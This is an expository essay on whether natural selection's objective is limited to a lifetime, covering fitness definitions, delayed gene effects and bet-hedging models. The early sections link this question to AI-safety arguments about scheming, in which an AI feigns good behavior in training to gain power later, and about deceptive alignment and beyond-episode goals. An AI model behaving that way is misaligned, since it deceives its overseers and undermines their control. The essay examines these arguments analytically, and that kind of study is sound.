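# Whether natural selection's objective is itself bounded in time

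## The premise that evolution selected only for results within a lifetime

Natural selection is the process by which inherited traits that help organisms survive and reproduce become more common over generations. A gene spreads because of effects its copies have already had, so selection involves no foresight. A gene that speeds an animal's escape from a predator has its benefit within seconds, while a gene that leads a mother to stock a nest for young she will never meet has its benefit months later. The selection horizon is the longest delay at which an effect of a gene can still change how common that gene becomes. Whether this horizon has a fixed limit, and whether that limit is the organism's death, are questions for evolutionary biology and its philosophy.

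They have also become questions for people who study the risks of artificial intelligence. These writers often treat human evolution as a precedent for machine learning, since in both cases a process that favors some behavior over other behavior ends up producing agents with aims of their own. AI 2027's *AI Goals Forecast*, for example, cites human evolution and learning as some evidence that training can give an AI system proxy goals, meaning goals that merely went along with success during training. One use of the precedent concerns time:

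1. Natural selection shaped humans only according to results within a lifetime.
2. Some humans nevertheless care about times long after their own deaths.
3. An agent's goals can therefore reach further into the future than the horizon of the process that made the agent.
4. Training an AI system in short episodes may therefore also produce goals that reach past the episode.

Few people would dispute that some humans care about the distant future. Longtermists, for example, explicitly hold that effects on the far future matter a great deal. The claim that evolution selected only for results within a lifetime is much less secure, and not all writers who draw on evolution make it.

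### How authors state the premise

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses the precedent in *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might feign good behavior during training to gain power later. In his version, evolution does not select for or against creatures based on the effects of their actions in a trillion years, because it has been running for only a few billion, yet some humans aim at trillion-year outcomes anyway. His premise is far weaker than a lifetime limit, since it would hold whether selection responded to effects ten years away or ten million years away.

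Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) write in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* that humans evolved to seek the approval of local peers and also grow up seeking it. When people have the means, however, they often pursue the approval of far larger numbers, across the world or even across generations. The paper uses this as an example of broadly-scoped goals, which apply over long periods, at large scales or in unfamiliar situations. The example concerns the scope of the original desire, which was for the approval of people nearby. It does not estimate how long the effects of approval-seeking continued to change gene frequencies.

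The lifetime limit is mostly implicit, because writers tend to measure evolutionary success at the next generation and leave the reader to infer the limit. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, the reader has to imagine giving up the enjoyment of art and then say whether the decision depended on the number of "offspring and kin's-offspring you'll have in the next generation". A participant in the dialogue *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* likewise measures humans by the relative frequency of their genes in the next generation. Such a count can be complete while the parents are still alive, which may be why it is so easily taken to imply a limit of one lifetime.

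The disagreement surfaced in an exchange about deceptive alignment, in which an AI system behaves well in training only so that it can pursue other goals later. In *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, Wheaton lists long-term goals that span episodes among the four properties such a system would need, and argues that training would be slow to instill such goals because each adjustment responds only to small, immediate improvements. A reader objected that the same reasoning would seem to rule out humans who plan for billions of years ahead, although evolution shaped humans according to how their genes fared over perhaps one to three generations. Wheaton asked why only a few generations should have mattered, given that the effects of genes continue indefinitely.

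Other participants in these debates disagree just as widely. One has equated inclusive fitness (explained below) with roughly the number of one's grandchildren, a span of about fifty years. Another has taken it to include the success of one's genes for all time.

A lifetime limit does apply to a related process, learning. Pope observes in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that each generation of animals loses what it has learned when it dies, so information passes to the next only through changes to the genome. (He goes on to discuss humans, who have culture, as the exception.) This limits what a brain can retain, but it does not follow that selection among genomes also stops at the end of a lifetime.

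### Episodes in machine learning

In reinforcement learning, the other half of the analogy, a system acts and receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the system's parameters to make rewarded behavior more likely. The gradient is the direction of each adjustment. In ordinary usage, an episode is a unit of activity, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user, at the end of which the training process gives a reward.

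Carlsmith calls this the intuitive episode, and warns that choosing one does not determine how far ahead training pushes a system to plan. For example, language models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, but their training also favors internal computation that helps with later tokens. A developer who treated each token as an episode would therefore be wrong to assume that nothing in training encouraged the model to prepare for later ones.

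He therefore works with a second concept, the incentivized episode, which is the span after an action within which its consequences can directly affect how training changes the model. If training runs from January 1 to July 1, 2023, the longest possible incentivized episode is six months, because training can't respond to consequences that take longer than that to happen. The actual span may be much shorter. If the system earns reward for the gold coins it collects in ten minutes, and nothing that happens later affects its parameters, the incentivized episode is ten minutes long.

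The word "directly" narrows this definition. If a supervisor rewards a business decision today because she expects it to bring in profits five years from now, training depends on her forecast and not on the profits themselves, so Carlsmith does not extend the incentivized episode to cover the five years. Nor does he extend it when two goals earn the same reward and training happens to settle on the longer-term one. If "collect coins for ten minutes" and "collect coins forever" perform equally well, and the system acquires the second because it is simpler to represent, the incentivized episode is still ten minutes. "Collect coins forever" is then a beyond-episode goal, meaning one that concerns outcomes after the incentivized episode ends.

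Carlsmith suggests that a model could learn a goal with no time limit because goals do not come with time limits by default. A model that learns to solve a mathematics problem in five minutes may still have solving it as a goal after the five minutes run out. Ngo and colleagues add that a goal with fewer restrictions may be easier to represent, since "follow instructions" is simpler than "follow instructions up to a particular time step". However, if the model spends its five minutes writing a letter that urges the world to solve the problem within a century, it earns a poor reward, and training will push against whatever goal produced the letter.

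Carlsmith sees a loose human parallel in people who began with a messy mix of drives and habits, reflected on them, and concluded that what they really wanted lay in the very distant future. He is doubtful about using this as evidence, because many people never reflect in this way, and many who do still choose short-term aims.

Like the January-to-July example, the trillion-year version of the evolutionary premise infers a ceiling from a process's total running time. The lifetime version resembles the claim that coins collected after ten minutes do not count. Running time alone cannot establish that claim, because it depends on how the process works.

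### How selection changes gene frequencies

Popular Science's *Yes, humans are still evolving* defines evolution as a change over time in how common different gene variants are within a population. It is not a force that steers a species toward a goal. New variants come from mutation, and every person is born with about 70 mutations that neither parent had. Chance alone makes some variants more common and others rarer, which is called drift. Natural selection occurs when heritable variants differ in how well their carriers survive and reproduce.

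Fitness is a measure of how well a gene, type or organism tends to do this. Biologists define it in several ways, which differ in the time span they cover, but a simple version is enough to show the mechanism. Take a species that reproduces without sex and has two types, A and B, in equal numbers. Each A leaves three surviving offspring on average and each B leaves two, so the population average is 2.5. Relative fitness is a type's fitness divided by that average, which gives 1.2 for A and 0.8 for B. The share of A in the next generation is its present share multiplied by its relative fitness:

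p′ = p × (w_A / w̄) = 0.5 × (3 / 2.5) = 0.6

Here p is the frequency of A now, p′ is its frequency one generation later, w_A is the fitness of A, and w̄ is the average fitness of the population. Only differences in relative fitness change the composition of the population, so if a drought halves the number of surviving offspring for both types, to 1.5 for A and 1 for B, the share of A still rises to 0.6.

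An organism can also affect the spread of its genes through relatives, who are likely to carry copies of the same variants. Inclusive fitness is the accounting that takes this into consideration. It covers an organism's effects on its own reproduction and its effects on the reproduction of others, with the latter weighted by relatedness. The biologist W. D. Hamilton set out the idea in 1964, and the condition that bears his name states when selection favors a gene for helping:

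rb > c

The cost, c, is the number of offspring the helper gives up, and the benefit, b, is the number the recipient gains. Relatedness, r, measures how much more likely the recipient is than an average member of the population to carry the helper's gene. For full siblings r is one half, and for first cousins it is one eighth. Selection therefore favors a gene that makes its carrier give up one offspring so that a full sister can have three more, since ½ × 3 is 1.5, which exceeds 1. It does not favor the same sacrifice for a first cousin, since ⅛ × 3 is 0.375.

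Relatedness is measured against an average member of the population. As Eliezer Yudkowsky notes in the 2007 essay *Thou Art Godshatter*, a person shares about 95 percent of their genes with a chimpanzee, but this has no bearing on relatedness, which depends on shared variation within a breeding population. Suppose a woman in a large population has inherited from her mother a variant whose frequency is 1 percent. Her sister has a one-half chance of having received the same maternal copy. Otherwise she received their mother's other copy, which has the ordinary 1 percent chance of being that variant. Her total chance of having inherited the variant from their mother is therefore 50.5 percent. This is 49.5 points above the 1 percent baseline, half of the 99 points by which the woman herself exceeds it.

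### Gene copies outlast the organism

The basic objection to the lifetime premise is that Hamilton's rule does not require the helper to be alive when the benefit arrives. After an organism dies, copies of its genes remain in its descendants and other kin, where they continue to multiply or disappear. If a trait of the dead organism affects what happens to those copies, it still changes gene frequencies. This is a posthumous effect, meaning an effect of a trait on survival or reproduction that occurs after the organism with the trait has died.

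A female Pacific salmon buries her eggs in a gravel nest and dies within weeks, before they hatch. When she dies, she has no hatched young, whether or not she dug deep enough to protect the eggs from winter floods. The benefit of deeper digging appears months later, when more of her young hatch. If females dig to different depths because of heritable differences, the genes behind deeper digging become more common, even though the mothers die before the benefit appears.

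Kin matter in longer-lived species too. The Conversation's *Evolutionary geneticists spot natural selection happening now in people* discusses why selection might act on variants that affect human survival at ages when most people have stopped having children. One possibility is that some men become fathers in old age. Another is that older people help relatives who carry the same variants, most directly their own children. They give this help while alive, but their children may go on reproducing for years after they die.

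A defender of the lifetime premise can reply that the survival of a salmon's young can be treated as part of the young's own fitness, so that the mother's fitness is counted only up to the point when she lays her eggs. Biologists differ on how to divide the credit between parent and offspring, which is partly a matter of convention. But the choice does not change how many salmon hatch or which genes they carry.

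### Three questions about evolution's "objective"

Much of the confusion comes from the word "objective", which can refer to three separate things.

In a single generation, selection makes some variants more common and others less common, depending on which individuals survive and reproduce in that time. Descendants who do not yet exist cannot affect this change.

What many generations of selection respond to together is a separate question. In a second hypothetical species, which reproduces without sex, an ordinary individual leaves two offspring. A new variant makes its carriers put less yolk into every egg, however many they lay, and the saving lets a healthy carrier leave three offspring. But young from these poorer eggs are stunted and leave half as many offspring as they otherwise would. The first carrier hatched from an ordinary egg, so it leaves three. Those three inherit the variant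 and are stunted, so each leaves 1.5 on average, as does each of their own offspring.

| | Offspring | Grand-offspring | Great-grand-offspring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary individual | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| First carrier of the variant | 3 | 4.5 | 6.75 |

An observer who counted offspring, or even grand-offspring, would conclude that the variant was ahead. One generation later it falls behind, and it keeps losing ground after that. No single round of selection depends on the number of great-grand-offspring, yet repeated rounds remove the variant because its carriers pass on a harm to their young. The selection horizon of the whole series may therefore be longer than the interval covered by any one round.

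The last consideration is what the evolved organism wants. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, on the site If Anyone Builds It, gives the example of squirrels, which hoard nuts by instinct. Hoarders survived more winters, so the instinct spread without any squirrel needing to understand winter. *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* makes the general point that we have no reason to expect evolved minds to pursue inclusive fitness itself, but do have reason to expect them to pursue the traits that selection actually favored. The outer objective of a selection or training process is what it in fact favors. An agent's goal horizon is how far into the future its own goals reach, and it need not match the selection horizon.

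A goal's time horizon can be shorter or longer than that of the effects selection acted on. *Thou Art Godshatter* describes an animal that eats sugary food in the fall, stores the calories as fat, survives the winter on that fat, mates in spring, and has young in summer. The animal's goal of eating something sweet had a horizon of a few seconds, but the effects that made the craving common took most of a year to arrive. Longtermists are the opposite case, with goals that extend past any result selection could have acted on so far.

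In the disputed argument, the remark about people who care about the far future is a claim about what organisms want. The remark about lifetimes could describe a single round of selection, in which case it means little more than that selection works one generation at a time. It could also describe the whole series of rounds that produced humans, which would make it a claim about every delayed effect that human genes have ever had.

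## Whether the definition of fitness contains a time limit

If fitness meant an organism's number of offspring, the lifetime premise would be close to true by definition, because an effect on great-grandchildren would not be an effect on fitness. Some biologists have written as if it does mean this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* quotes C. H. Waddington, who described the fittest individuals as those "most effective in leaving gametes [eggs and sperm] to the next generation". Philosophers of biology have argued for decades over whether any such definition holds in general, and part of that argument is about time.

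### Fitness as an expected number of offspring

Waddington's wording is open to an old objection. If the fittest organisms are by definition the ones that leave the most offspring, then "the fittest leave the most offspring" explains nothing. In response, Robert Brandon (1978) and Susan Mills and John Beatty (1979) proposed the propensity interpretation, which treats fitness as a disposition, like the fragility of a glass. An organism can be fit even if bad luck kills it before it breeds, just as a glass can be fragile even if nobody ever drops it.

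To compare organisms, biologists also need a number. Brandon took the average of an organism's possible numbers of offspring, weighted by their probabilities:

A(O, E) = Σ P(Qᵢ) × Qᵢ

Fitness can be defined as the expected number of offspring an organism will have in a given environment, which is the sum of each possible number of offspring multiplied by its probability. For example, an organism with an equal chance of having zero or two offspring has a fitness of 1. The calculation covers only one generation.

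*A New Foundation for the Propensity Interpretation of Fitness* (Pence and Ramsey, 2013) distinguishes the propensity interpretation from the formula. The interpretation is the broad claim that fitness is a disposition to reproduce, and it sets no time limit for reproductive success. Only the formula imposes the one-generation limit, so someone can reject the formula and keep the interpretation.

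### Sterility that arrives late

Pence and Ramsey reject Brandon's formula partly because of a mutation that James Crow and Motoo Kimura discussed in 1956. In some species of fruit fly, the "grandchildless" mutation does not change how many offspring a fly has, but makes them all sterile. The formula gives the same fitness to flies with and without the mutation, even though the line of a fly with the mutation will end with its offspring.

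Counting only the offspring that survive to adulthood would deal with a bird that lays too many eggs and cannot feed the chicks, but not with the flies, whose offspring survive but cannot breed. Counting grandchildren works for the flies, but it fails for species in which some mutations cause sterility only after dozens of generations. Ahmed and Hodgkin (2000) linked one such mutation in the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* to a protein that the worm needs to copy telomeres, the protective caps at the ends of chromosomes. Without the protein, the caps get shorter each generation until the line can no longer reproduce. These worms breed within days of hatching, so dozens of generations take only a few months, but that is still much longer than a worm's lifespan of two or three weeks.

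Any other fixed number of generations has the same weakness. If biologists counted descendants in the fiftieth generation, they would miss a mutation that caused sterility in the fifty-first. Pence and Ramsey add that even a number large enough for every species alive today might not be large enough for species that evolve later.

Someone who wants to keep a one-generation count could weight each offspring, counting a sterile fly as zero and a weak one as a half. Pence and Ramsey reply that the weight is itself a measure of the offspring's fitness, which makes the definition circular. They add that a sterile offspring gets no weight because it will give the parent no grandchildren, so the count covers later generations after all. For the worms, the right weight for the first generation depends on what happens dozens of generations later, and, as with the salmon's young, crediting that effect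 to the offspring does not make it arrive sooner.

The timing of reproduction causes a separate problem. Suppose one organism has two offspring at age five, another has two at age ten, and their descendants do the same. In year ten the early breeder gains four grandchildren, while the late breeder has just had its two offspring. Comparing them generation by generation would always show a tie, so an adequate measure has to use time instead of the number of generations.

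### A measure with no end date

Pence and Ramsey therefore propose a measure without a cut-off. They begin with every way in which an organism's line might turn out, from early death to a large population of descendants, and attach a probability to each. Fitness is then

F = exp( lim(t→∞) (1/t) × E[ln N(t)] )

N(t) is the number of descendants alive at time t, and E is the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability. The natural logarithm, ln, turns multiplication into addition, which suits populations because they grow by multiplying. Dividing by t gives the average growth per unit of time, and the limit extends the period indefinitely. The exp reverses the logarithm, so F is the factor by which the line multiplies per unit of time. If a line doubles every year without fail, N(t) is 2ᵗ and its logarithm is t × ln 2. Dividing by t leaves ln 2, so F is 2.

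Pence and Ramsey found that fitness can't be defined as the expected number of descendants in the infinite future. If every line eventually dies out, that number is zero for all organisms. If some lines survive, the number may grow without bound, in which case the doubling line and the tripling line would both have infinite fitness. It may also fluctuate without ever settling on a value.

Their own formula still needs three conditions:

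- The line must have some chance of surviving to any given time. Pence and Ramsey concede that this is biologically unrealistic, and suggest treating a line as extinct once it falls below a small threshold, or adding random environmental variation to the model.
- The probabilities must come from a stationary process. Good and bad years may alternate at random, but the overall pattern of good and bad years has to stay the same.
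- The average logarithm of growth must be bounded, which is a purely technical requirement.

These conditions rule out chaotic population dynamics and any effect of crowding on survival or reproduction. More general models cover those cases, but Pence and Ramsey accept that their formula alone is not a complete answer. Even the grandchildless fly fails the first condition, because its line is certain to end. Taken literally, the formula gives the fly a fitness of zero, which ranks it correctly, but the conditions do not guarantee that ranking.

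Mathematical biologists had independently arrived at the same quantity, which supports the formula. The logarithm of F equals a measure that Shripad Tuljapurkar developed for populations in changing environments, and Cohen and Heyde (1985) used that measure to estimate the average growth rate of striped bass in the Potomac River with high accuracy. Pence and Ramsey also show that F reduces approximately to Brandon's expected number of offspring if nothing the organism does affects later generations differently from the first and random variation in offspring numbers is negligible. This bears on the lifetime premise because counting offspring gives the right answer only where delayed effects are absent, so the count cannot be evidence that they are absent.

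However, F does not reflect everything that happens over its infinite time span. Suppose a trait doubles the number of an organism's descendants once, and afterwards its line grows at the same rate as everyone else's. The doubling adds ln 2 to the logarithm of N(t), but the formula divides this by an ever larger t, so the contribution approaches zero. F is therefore the same with or without the trait, even though the organism has twice as many descendants from then on. Pence and Ramsey want F to include all future causal influences, but it leaves out the effect of this doubling.

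F may also include too much. In *Evolvability*, Bourrat, Deaven and Villegas (2024) imagine an ancient aquatic organism, some of whose possible descendants have wings and live on land. All of these descendants count toward its F, which therefore has little to do with how well the organism suited the water it lived in. In another hypothetical case, two early Mesozoic reptiles are equally well adapted to their surroundings. The descendants of one include the tuatara, which still lives in New Zealand, while the other's relatives have died out, perhaps because they were specialists and could not cope when conditions changed. Bourrat and colleagues divide F into adaptation to the present environment, the robustness of that adaptation, and two forms of evolvability, which is the capacity to produce useful new variation. They see this breadth as a strength of F, but it means that distant descendants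 can raise an organism's F even if they did not cause any of its genes to spread.

F also does not count copies of genes. In a sexual species, a child receives half of a parent's genes and a grandchild about a quarter. Ramsey himself had objected in 2006 that remote descendants of two organisms may be about equally related to both. He and Pence later replied that an organism counts as a descendant however small its genetic share. That is reasonable for the fitness of an organism, but it is not enough for the selection horizon of a gene, because a descendant that did not inherit the gene adds no copies of it.

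### How a process without foresight can have long-term results

Brandon made a more basic objection to long-term definitions in 1990. "Selection has no foresight", he wrote, and it cannot act on differences in organisms' chances of having descendants in the remote future. It consists only of present differences in survival and reproduction. He argued that if fitness is supposed to describe a cause of evolution, it should be short-term as well.

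Elliott Sober (2001), in *The Two Faces of Fitness*, answered that long-term probabilities "imply foresight no more than short-term probabilities do". Brandon's own formula uses an expected number of offspring, which also refers to future events, so any objection to such references would apply to it too. Sober considered long-term fitness coherent and useful for some problems, but did not think it made short-term fitness any less useful.

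Pence and Ramsey agree, and compare fitness to the half-life of uranium. A half-life describes what will happen to a sample over thousands of years or more, but the decay itself depends on the atoms as they are now, not on their future.

The comparison with half-life shows that a statement about the distant future can describe a process that works only in the present, but it doesn't explain how selection comes to respond to a delayed effect. A uranium atom has the same chance of decaying this year as next year, so its half-life can be calculated from that chance alone. But a worm whose remote descendants will be sterile may have an ordinary number of offspring today, and that number gives no information about the later sterility.

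Abrams (2009), in *The Unity of Fitness*, supplies the missing step. He describes a population by its state, such as the number of organisms of each type, and asks how likely it is to move from one state to another in a single generation. Probabilities over two generations follow from these:

Pr₂(k | i) = Σⱼ Pr₁(k | j) × Pr₁(j | i)

The chance of going from state i to state k in two generations is the chance of going from i to j times the chance of going from j to k, summed over every possible intermediate state j. Suppose that an organism and each of its offspring have a 25 percent chance of leaving no offspring, a 50 percent chance of leaving one, and a 25 percent chance of leaving two. The line ends within two generations if the organism has no offspring (0.25), has one that leaves none (0.5 × 0.25), or has two that both leave none (0.25 × 0.25²), which gives a total probability of about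 0.39. The calculation uses only single-generation probabilities, and repeating it gives the probabilities for a hundred generations or a thousand.

To account for delayed effects, the state has to include more than the number of organisms. Abrams allows it to include the types of offspring, where they live, what help they receive from their parents and how their parents have changed the environment. For the worms, it would include telomere length. A worm with shortened telomeres has offspring whose telomeres are shorter still, until the line becomes sterile. Selection in each generation depends only on which worms breed, but the early mutation can affect a much later generation because it leaves a physical difference in every generation in between. Abrams sums this up by saying that fitness "is defined globally but acts locally".

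He makes an exception for changes from outside the system. If a meteorite destroys a habitat, the earlier probabilities of birth and death there need not have implied anything about the destruction.

### Fitness over a chosen interval

Pence and Ramsey cite Abrams in their support, but they disagree with him about what counts as fitness. They want one measure that applies to every evolving system, whereas Abrams sees no reason to expect fitness to make sense without an interval of time. For him, type A is fitter than type B over an interval if A is more likely to have the larger percentage increase in frequency by the end. A type that multiplied for a long time, then exhausted a resource it needed and went extinct, would be fitter than its rival over the shorter interval and less fit over the longer one. The low-yolk variant follows the same pattern.

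Some older definitions contained an explicit deadline. In 1953 J. M. Thoday defined fitness as the probability of surviving for a given long period, such as 100 million years. Pence and Ramsey object that the date is arbitrary, because an event one year before it would count but an event one year after it would not. Abrams objects that if a whole population died out before the deadline, every fitness in it would be zero, which would imply that natural selection had never taken place there. W. S. Cooper (1984) avoided a deadline by using the expected time to extinction, but this average can also mislead. A type with a tiny chance of lasting trillions of years may have a longer expected time than a rival that is more likely to survive the next million years.

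On Abrams's account, a biologist can coherently measure fitness over one generation or one lifetime, depending on which evolutionary change they want to explain. This choice does not affect when later effects stop changing gene frequencies.

### What models assume and what they work out

Evolutionary modelers routinely use a short-term and a long-term measure of fitness in the same calculation. Smith, Doulcier and colleagues (2026) call these assigned and derived fitness in *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models* (*Genetics*). A modeler assigns short-term values to each type, such as its expected number of surviving offspring, and then derives what happens to the type in the long run.

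Their first example is a calculation by J. B. S. Haldane from 1927. In a population of constant size, ordinary individuals leave one surviving offspring on average. A new mutation raises this to 1 + s, where s is small. Haldane worked out that the mutation has a probability of about 2s of establishing itself. With an advantage of 1 percent, chance will therefore eliminate it about 98 times out of 100. Smith and colleagues also give the more general result, 2s/σ², where σ² is the variance in the number of offspring. Doubling the variance halves the mutation's chance of success, even though the assigned average is the same.

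They argue that the most basic quantities to assign are rates of birth, death and growth. If organisms give birth at rate b and die at rate d, their expected number of lifetime offspring is b/d, while their population grows at the rate b − d. When b is 0.2 per year and d is 0.1, each organism has two offspring on average and the population grows at a rate of 0.1 per year. If both rates double, each organism still has two offspring on average, but the population grows at a rate of 0.2. After ten years the slower type has grown by a factor of about 2.7 and the faster type by about 7.4, a difference that counts of lifetime offspring don't show.

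For the long term, Smith and colleagues prefer to follow gene lineages, meaning all the copies descended from one new mutation. Organisms die quickly, but the strategy a gene encodes can last much longer. A lineage succeeds if it spreads through the whole population and fails if it disappears. Effects that an organism has after its death fit naturally into this theory because births and deaths happen to organisms, but the long-term result belongs to the lineage.

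Even so, there is no single correct long-term measure, and two such measures can favor different plants. Smith and colleagues simulated an annual plant to find which germination probability selection would favor. Seeds that didn't germinate stayed dormant in the soil, and each year there was a 5 percent chance of a drought in which germinating seeds left no offspring. A new variant's long-run growth rate was highest when its germination probability was about 80 percent. Its chance of establishing itself was highest at a considerably lower probability, because more dormant seeds gave better protection against early extinction. The team kept the simulated populations small to exaggerate the role of chance, so the gap would probably be smaller in a large population.

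Crowding is a further difficulty. Smith and colleagues state that all biological populations are subject to density regulation, meaning that a successful type fills its environment and so lowers its own reproduction. Pence and Ramsey's formula excludes this effect. When two types coexist indefinitely, each has a long-run growth factor of 1, so the growth rate cannot rank them. For such cases, Smith and colleagues propose adding up a mutant lineage's abundance from its first appearance until it goes extinct, and comparing the result with what happens when the two types swap roles. The modeler does not have to choose an end date, because the period ends when the lineage goes extinct.

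### Whether selection has an objective at all

One can reject the search for a time limit on the ground that selection has no objective to limit. The essay that describes genetic fitness as a measure of selection strength argues that evolution favors particular traits, and that these keep changing. Dark moths did better than light ones when soot blackened English cities, and light ones did better again when the pollution fell. Some bacteria produce both a toxin that kills their competitors and an antidote to it. Once every survivor has the antidote, making the toxin wastes energy, so bacteria that stop making it take over. The antidote then becomes useless too, and when most bacteria have lost it, the toxin is worth producing again.

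Selection does not reliably raise average fitness. A bush that grows a trunk can shade its neighbors and take their share of water and nutrients. Once every plant has a trunk, they all shade one another, spend much of their energy on wood, and produce less fruit than the bushes did.

*Concepts of fitness and selection* reviews four definitions of fitness, including inclusive fitness, and concludes that under each one fitness can serve as a measure of the intensity of selection. According to the paper, this is why biologists can state the basic theory of evolution without mentioning fitness. In 2006, Roberta Millstein similarly defined selection without mentioning fitness, as a process in which physical differences between organisms are causally relevant to differences in reproductive success. Pence and Ramsey think biologists still need a measure of fitness to say which differences matter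 and how much. For example, every mammal has its own pattern of hair follicles, and hair may well affect survival, but it doesn't follow that selection favors one mammal over another because of its follicle pattern.

One reader of the essay on selection strength agreed that calling fitness "the objective" is sloppy shorthand, but compared evolution to the game of Go, in which the best tactics depend on the opponent while the condition for winning stays the same. The essayist replied that the bacteria are more like players who are supposed to win at first and later to lose. Another reader took evolution's reward to be the increase in a gene's frequency within a generation, the shortest interval Abrams would allow. In *Evolution's selection target depends on your weighting*, the forum writer tailcalled also objected that humans are one outcome of evolution among many, and that bacteria or trees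 arguably make up more of life.

The comparison with Go is more convincing on this point. Producing the toxin is favorable at one time and unfavorable at another, but in both phases the bacteria that spread are the ones that leave more copies of their genes than their competitors do. That relation stays constant even though the favored traits change. It need not be an objective that evolution maximizes. Smith and colleagues explicitly decline to claim that evolution maximizes fitness under any definition. They ask only which strategies tend to evolve, which is all the idea of a selection horizon requires.

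Changing conditions do affect the answer, however. If a gene's effect takes 200 generations to appear and the climate reverses every 50, the effect may no longer be beneficial when it appears. Pence and Ramsey's formula uses a stationary process, in which the overall pattern of conditions stays the same. The infinite limit in F summarizes where such a process would lead, so it is not evidence that a real trait ever spread because of its effects a million years later. Even in that process, the survivors of each generation depend only on what has already happened. A definition that stops at offspring is no better as evidence for the lifetime premise, since it leaves out later effects whether or not they change gene frequencies. How late an effect can still matter depends on its size and on what carries it through the generations in between, neither of which follows from a definition of fitness.

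## Mathematical models of delayed effects within a line of descent

A model can represent a delayed effect, such as the late sterility of the *C. elegans* worms, by applying the single-generation rule for selection repeatedly, with each type's fitness depending on what it has inherited. It needs no special long-range form of selection.

### Repeating the rule for one generation

Type A's share follows the rule p′ = p × (w_A / w̄), and type B's follows the same rule with its own fitness. Dividing one equation by the other cancels the population average, so each generation multiplies the ratio of A to B by w_A / w_B. After n generations,

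ratio of A to B = starting ratio × (w_A / w_B in generation 1) × … × (w_A / w_B in generation n)

In this simple model, the order of the factors does not change the product, so selection does not discount delayed effects. A variant that loses 10 percent of its offspring in the fiftieth generation ends up with the same ratio as one that loses 10 percent in the first.

In a hypothetical asexual species, a gene variant helps its first carriers but harms their great-grandchildren. Carriers and ordinary individuals start in equal numbers, and ordinary individuals leave two offspring each. The first carriers, their children and their grandchildren leave 2.2 each. Inherited damage builds up over these generations, so carriers from the great-grandchildren onward leave only 1.6 each.

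| Carriers that have just reproduced | Offspring per carrier | Carriers' share of the next generation |
|---|---|---|
| Founders | 2.2 | 52% |
| Children | 2.2 | 55% |
| Grandchildren | 2.2 | 57% |
| Great-grandchildren | 1.6 | 52% |
| Great-great-grandchildren | 1.6 | 46% |
| The generation after | 1.6 | 41% |

The variant spreads for three generations, then begins to decline when the great-grandchildren reproduce poorly. They carry the variant, so when they have fewer offspring, they pass on fewer copies of it.

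Delay can still protect a harmful variant in another way, because the variant may replace all its competitors before the harm appears. Smith and colleagues give a formula for how long a successful variant takes, on average, to spread through a whole population:

time to spread ≈ 2 × (ln(sN) + 0.577) / s generations

Here s is the variant's advantage and N is the population size. With an advantage of 10 percent in a population of 10,000, the variant takes about 150 generations to spread. If the harm took 200 generations to appear, there would usually be no ordinary individuals left by then, and selection could not remove the variant until a new mutation or a migrant brought the older version back. A variant with an advantage of 1 percent would take about 1,000 generations to spread, which leaves far more time for a late harm to appear while ordinary individuals remain.

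When there are many types, and mutation turns some into others, biologists put the numbers into a matrix. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, reviews the standard biological version. A list y(t) records how many organisms of each type exist in generation t, and a matrix M records how many offspring of each type every type produces. Multiplying by M moves the population forward one generation, so multiplying by it t times gives the population after t generations:

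y(t) = Mᵗ × y(0)

After many generations the result usually settles into a simple form:

y(t) ≈ λᵗ × c × v

The largest eigenvalue of M, λ, is the factor by which the population grows per generation in the long run. The list v gives the stable mix of types, and c is the number of founders, each weighted according to its type's long-run contribution.

This form accounts for the one-time doubling of descendants that Pence and Ramsey's formula misses, because the doubling leaves λ unchanged but doubles c.

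### Early leaders that lose in the long run

The environment can produce the same reversal without any inherited damage. Suppose good and bad years alternate and each organism lives for one year. Type A leaves 3 offspring in a good year and 0.3 in a bad one. Type B leaves 1.5 and 0.9. Each type starts with 100 organisms.

| After year | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (good) | 300 | 150 |
| 2 (bad) | 90 | 135 |
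| 3 (good) | 270 | 203 |
| 4 (bad) | 81 | 182 |
| 5 (good) | 243 | 273 |
| 20 (bad) | 35 | 2,011 |

A has the higher arithmetic mean, with 1.65 offspring a year against 1.2 for B. But populations multiply from year to year, so their size depends on the geometric mean, which is the square root of the product of the two values. This is √(3 × 0.3) = 0.95 for A and √(1.5 × 0.9) = 1.16 for B. Over 20 years A shrinks to 0.35 of its starting size, while B grows about 20-fold. Biologists who checked after the first or third year would still have found A ahead.

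Okabe, Yoshimura and Ito (2025), in *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability*, give the general version. If a population grows by a factor l₁ with probability p₁ and by l₂ with probability p₂, then

arithmetic mean = p₁l₁ + p₂l₂

geometric mean = l₁^p₁ × l₂^p₂

The logarithm of the geometric mean is the average of the logarithms of the growth factors, so it gives the long-run growth rate.

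If a coin toss decides each year's weather, the geometric means stay the same, but which type is ahead depends on chance. Type A has a 50 percent chance of being ahead of B after one year, 13 percent after 20 years and about 1 percent after 100. Yet the expected size of A, averaged over every possible sequence of weather, grows by a factor of 1.65 each year, or about 22,000-fold in 20 years. A few long runs of good years produce populations large enough to dominate the average, while the typical population of type A shrinks.

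### Dormant seeds and rare droughts

Type B is an example of bet-hedging. Weissman, Raynes and Weinreich (2024), in *Beyond the (geometric) mean*, describe bet-hedging as a strategy that reduces variation in a lineage's fitness across environments but lowers its arithmetic mean fitness.

The classic biological case is an annual plant whose dormant seeds form a seed bank in the soil. Suppose a seed that germinates leaves 5 seeds in a good year and none in a drought, a dormant seed has a 90 percent chance of surviving the year, and droughts come one year in five. If 75 percent of seeds germinate, a good year multiplies the number of seeds by 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 0.9, or about 3.98, and a drought multiplies it by 0.25 × 0.9, or about 0.23.

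| Seeds that germinate | Growth in a good year | Growth in a drought | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.00 | 0 | 4.00 | 0 |
| 95% | 4.80 | 0.05 | 3.85 | 1.88 |
| 75% | 3.98 | 0.23 | 3.23 | 2.24 |
| 50% | 2.95 | 0.45 | 2.45 | 2.03 |

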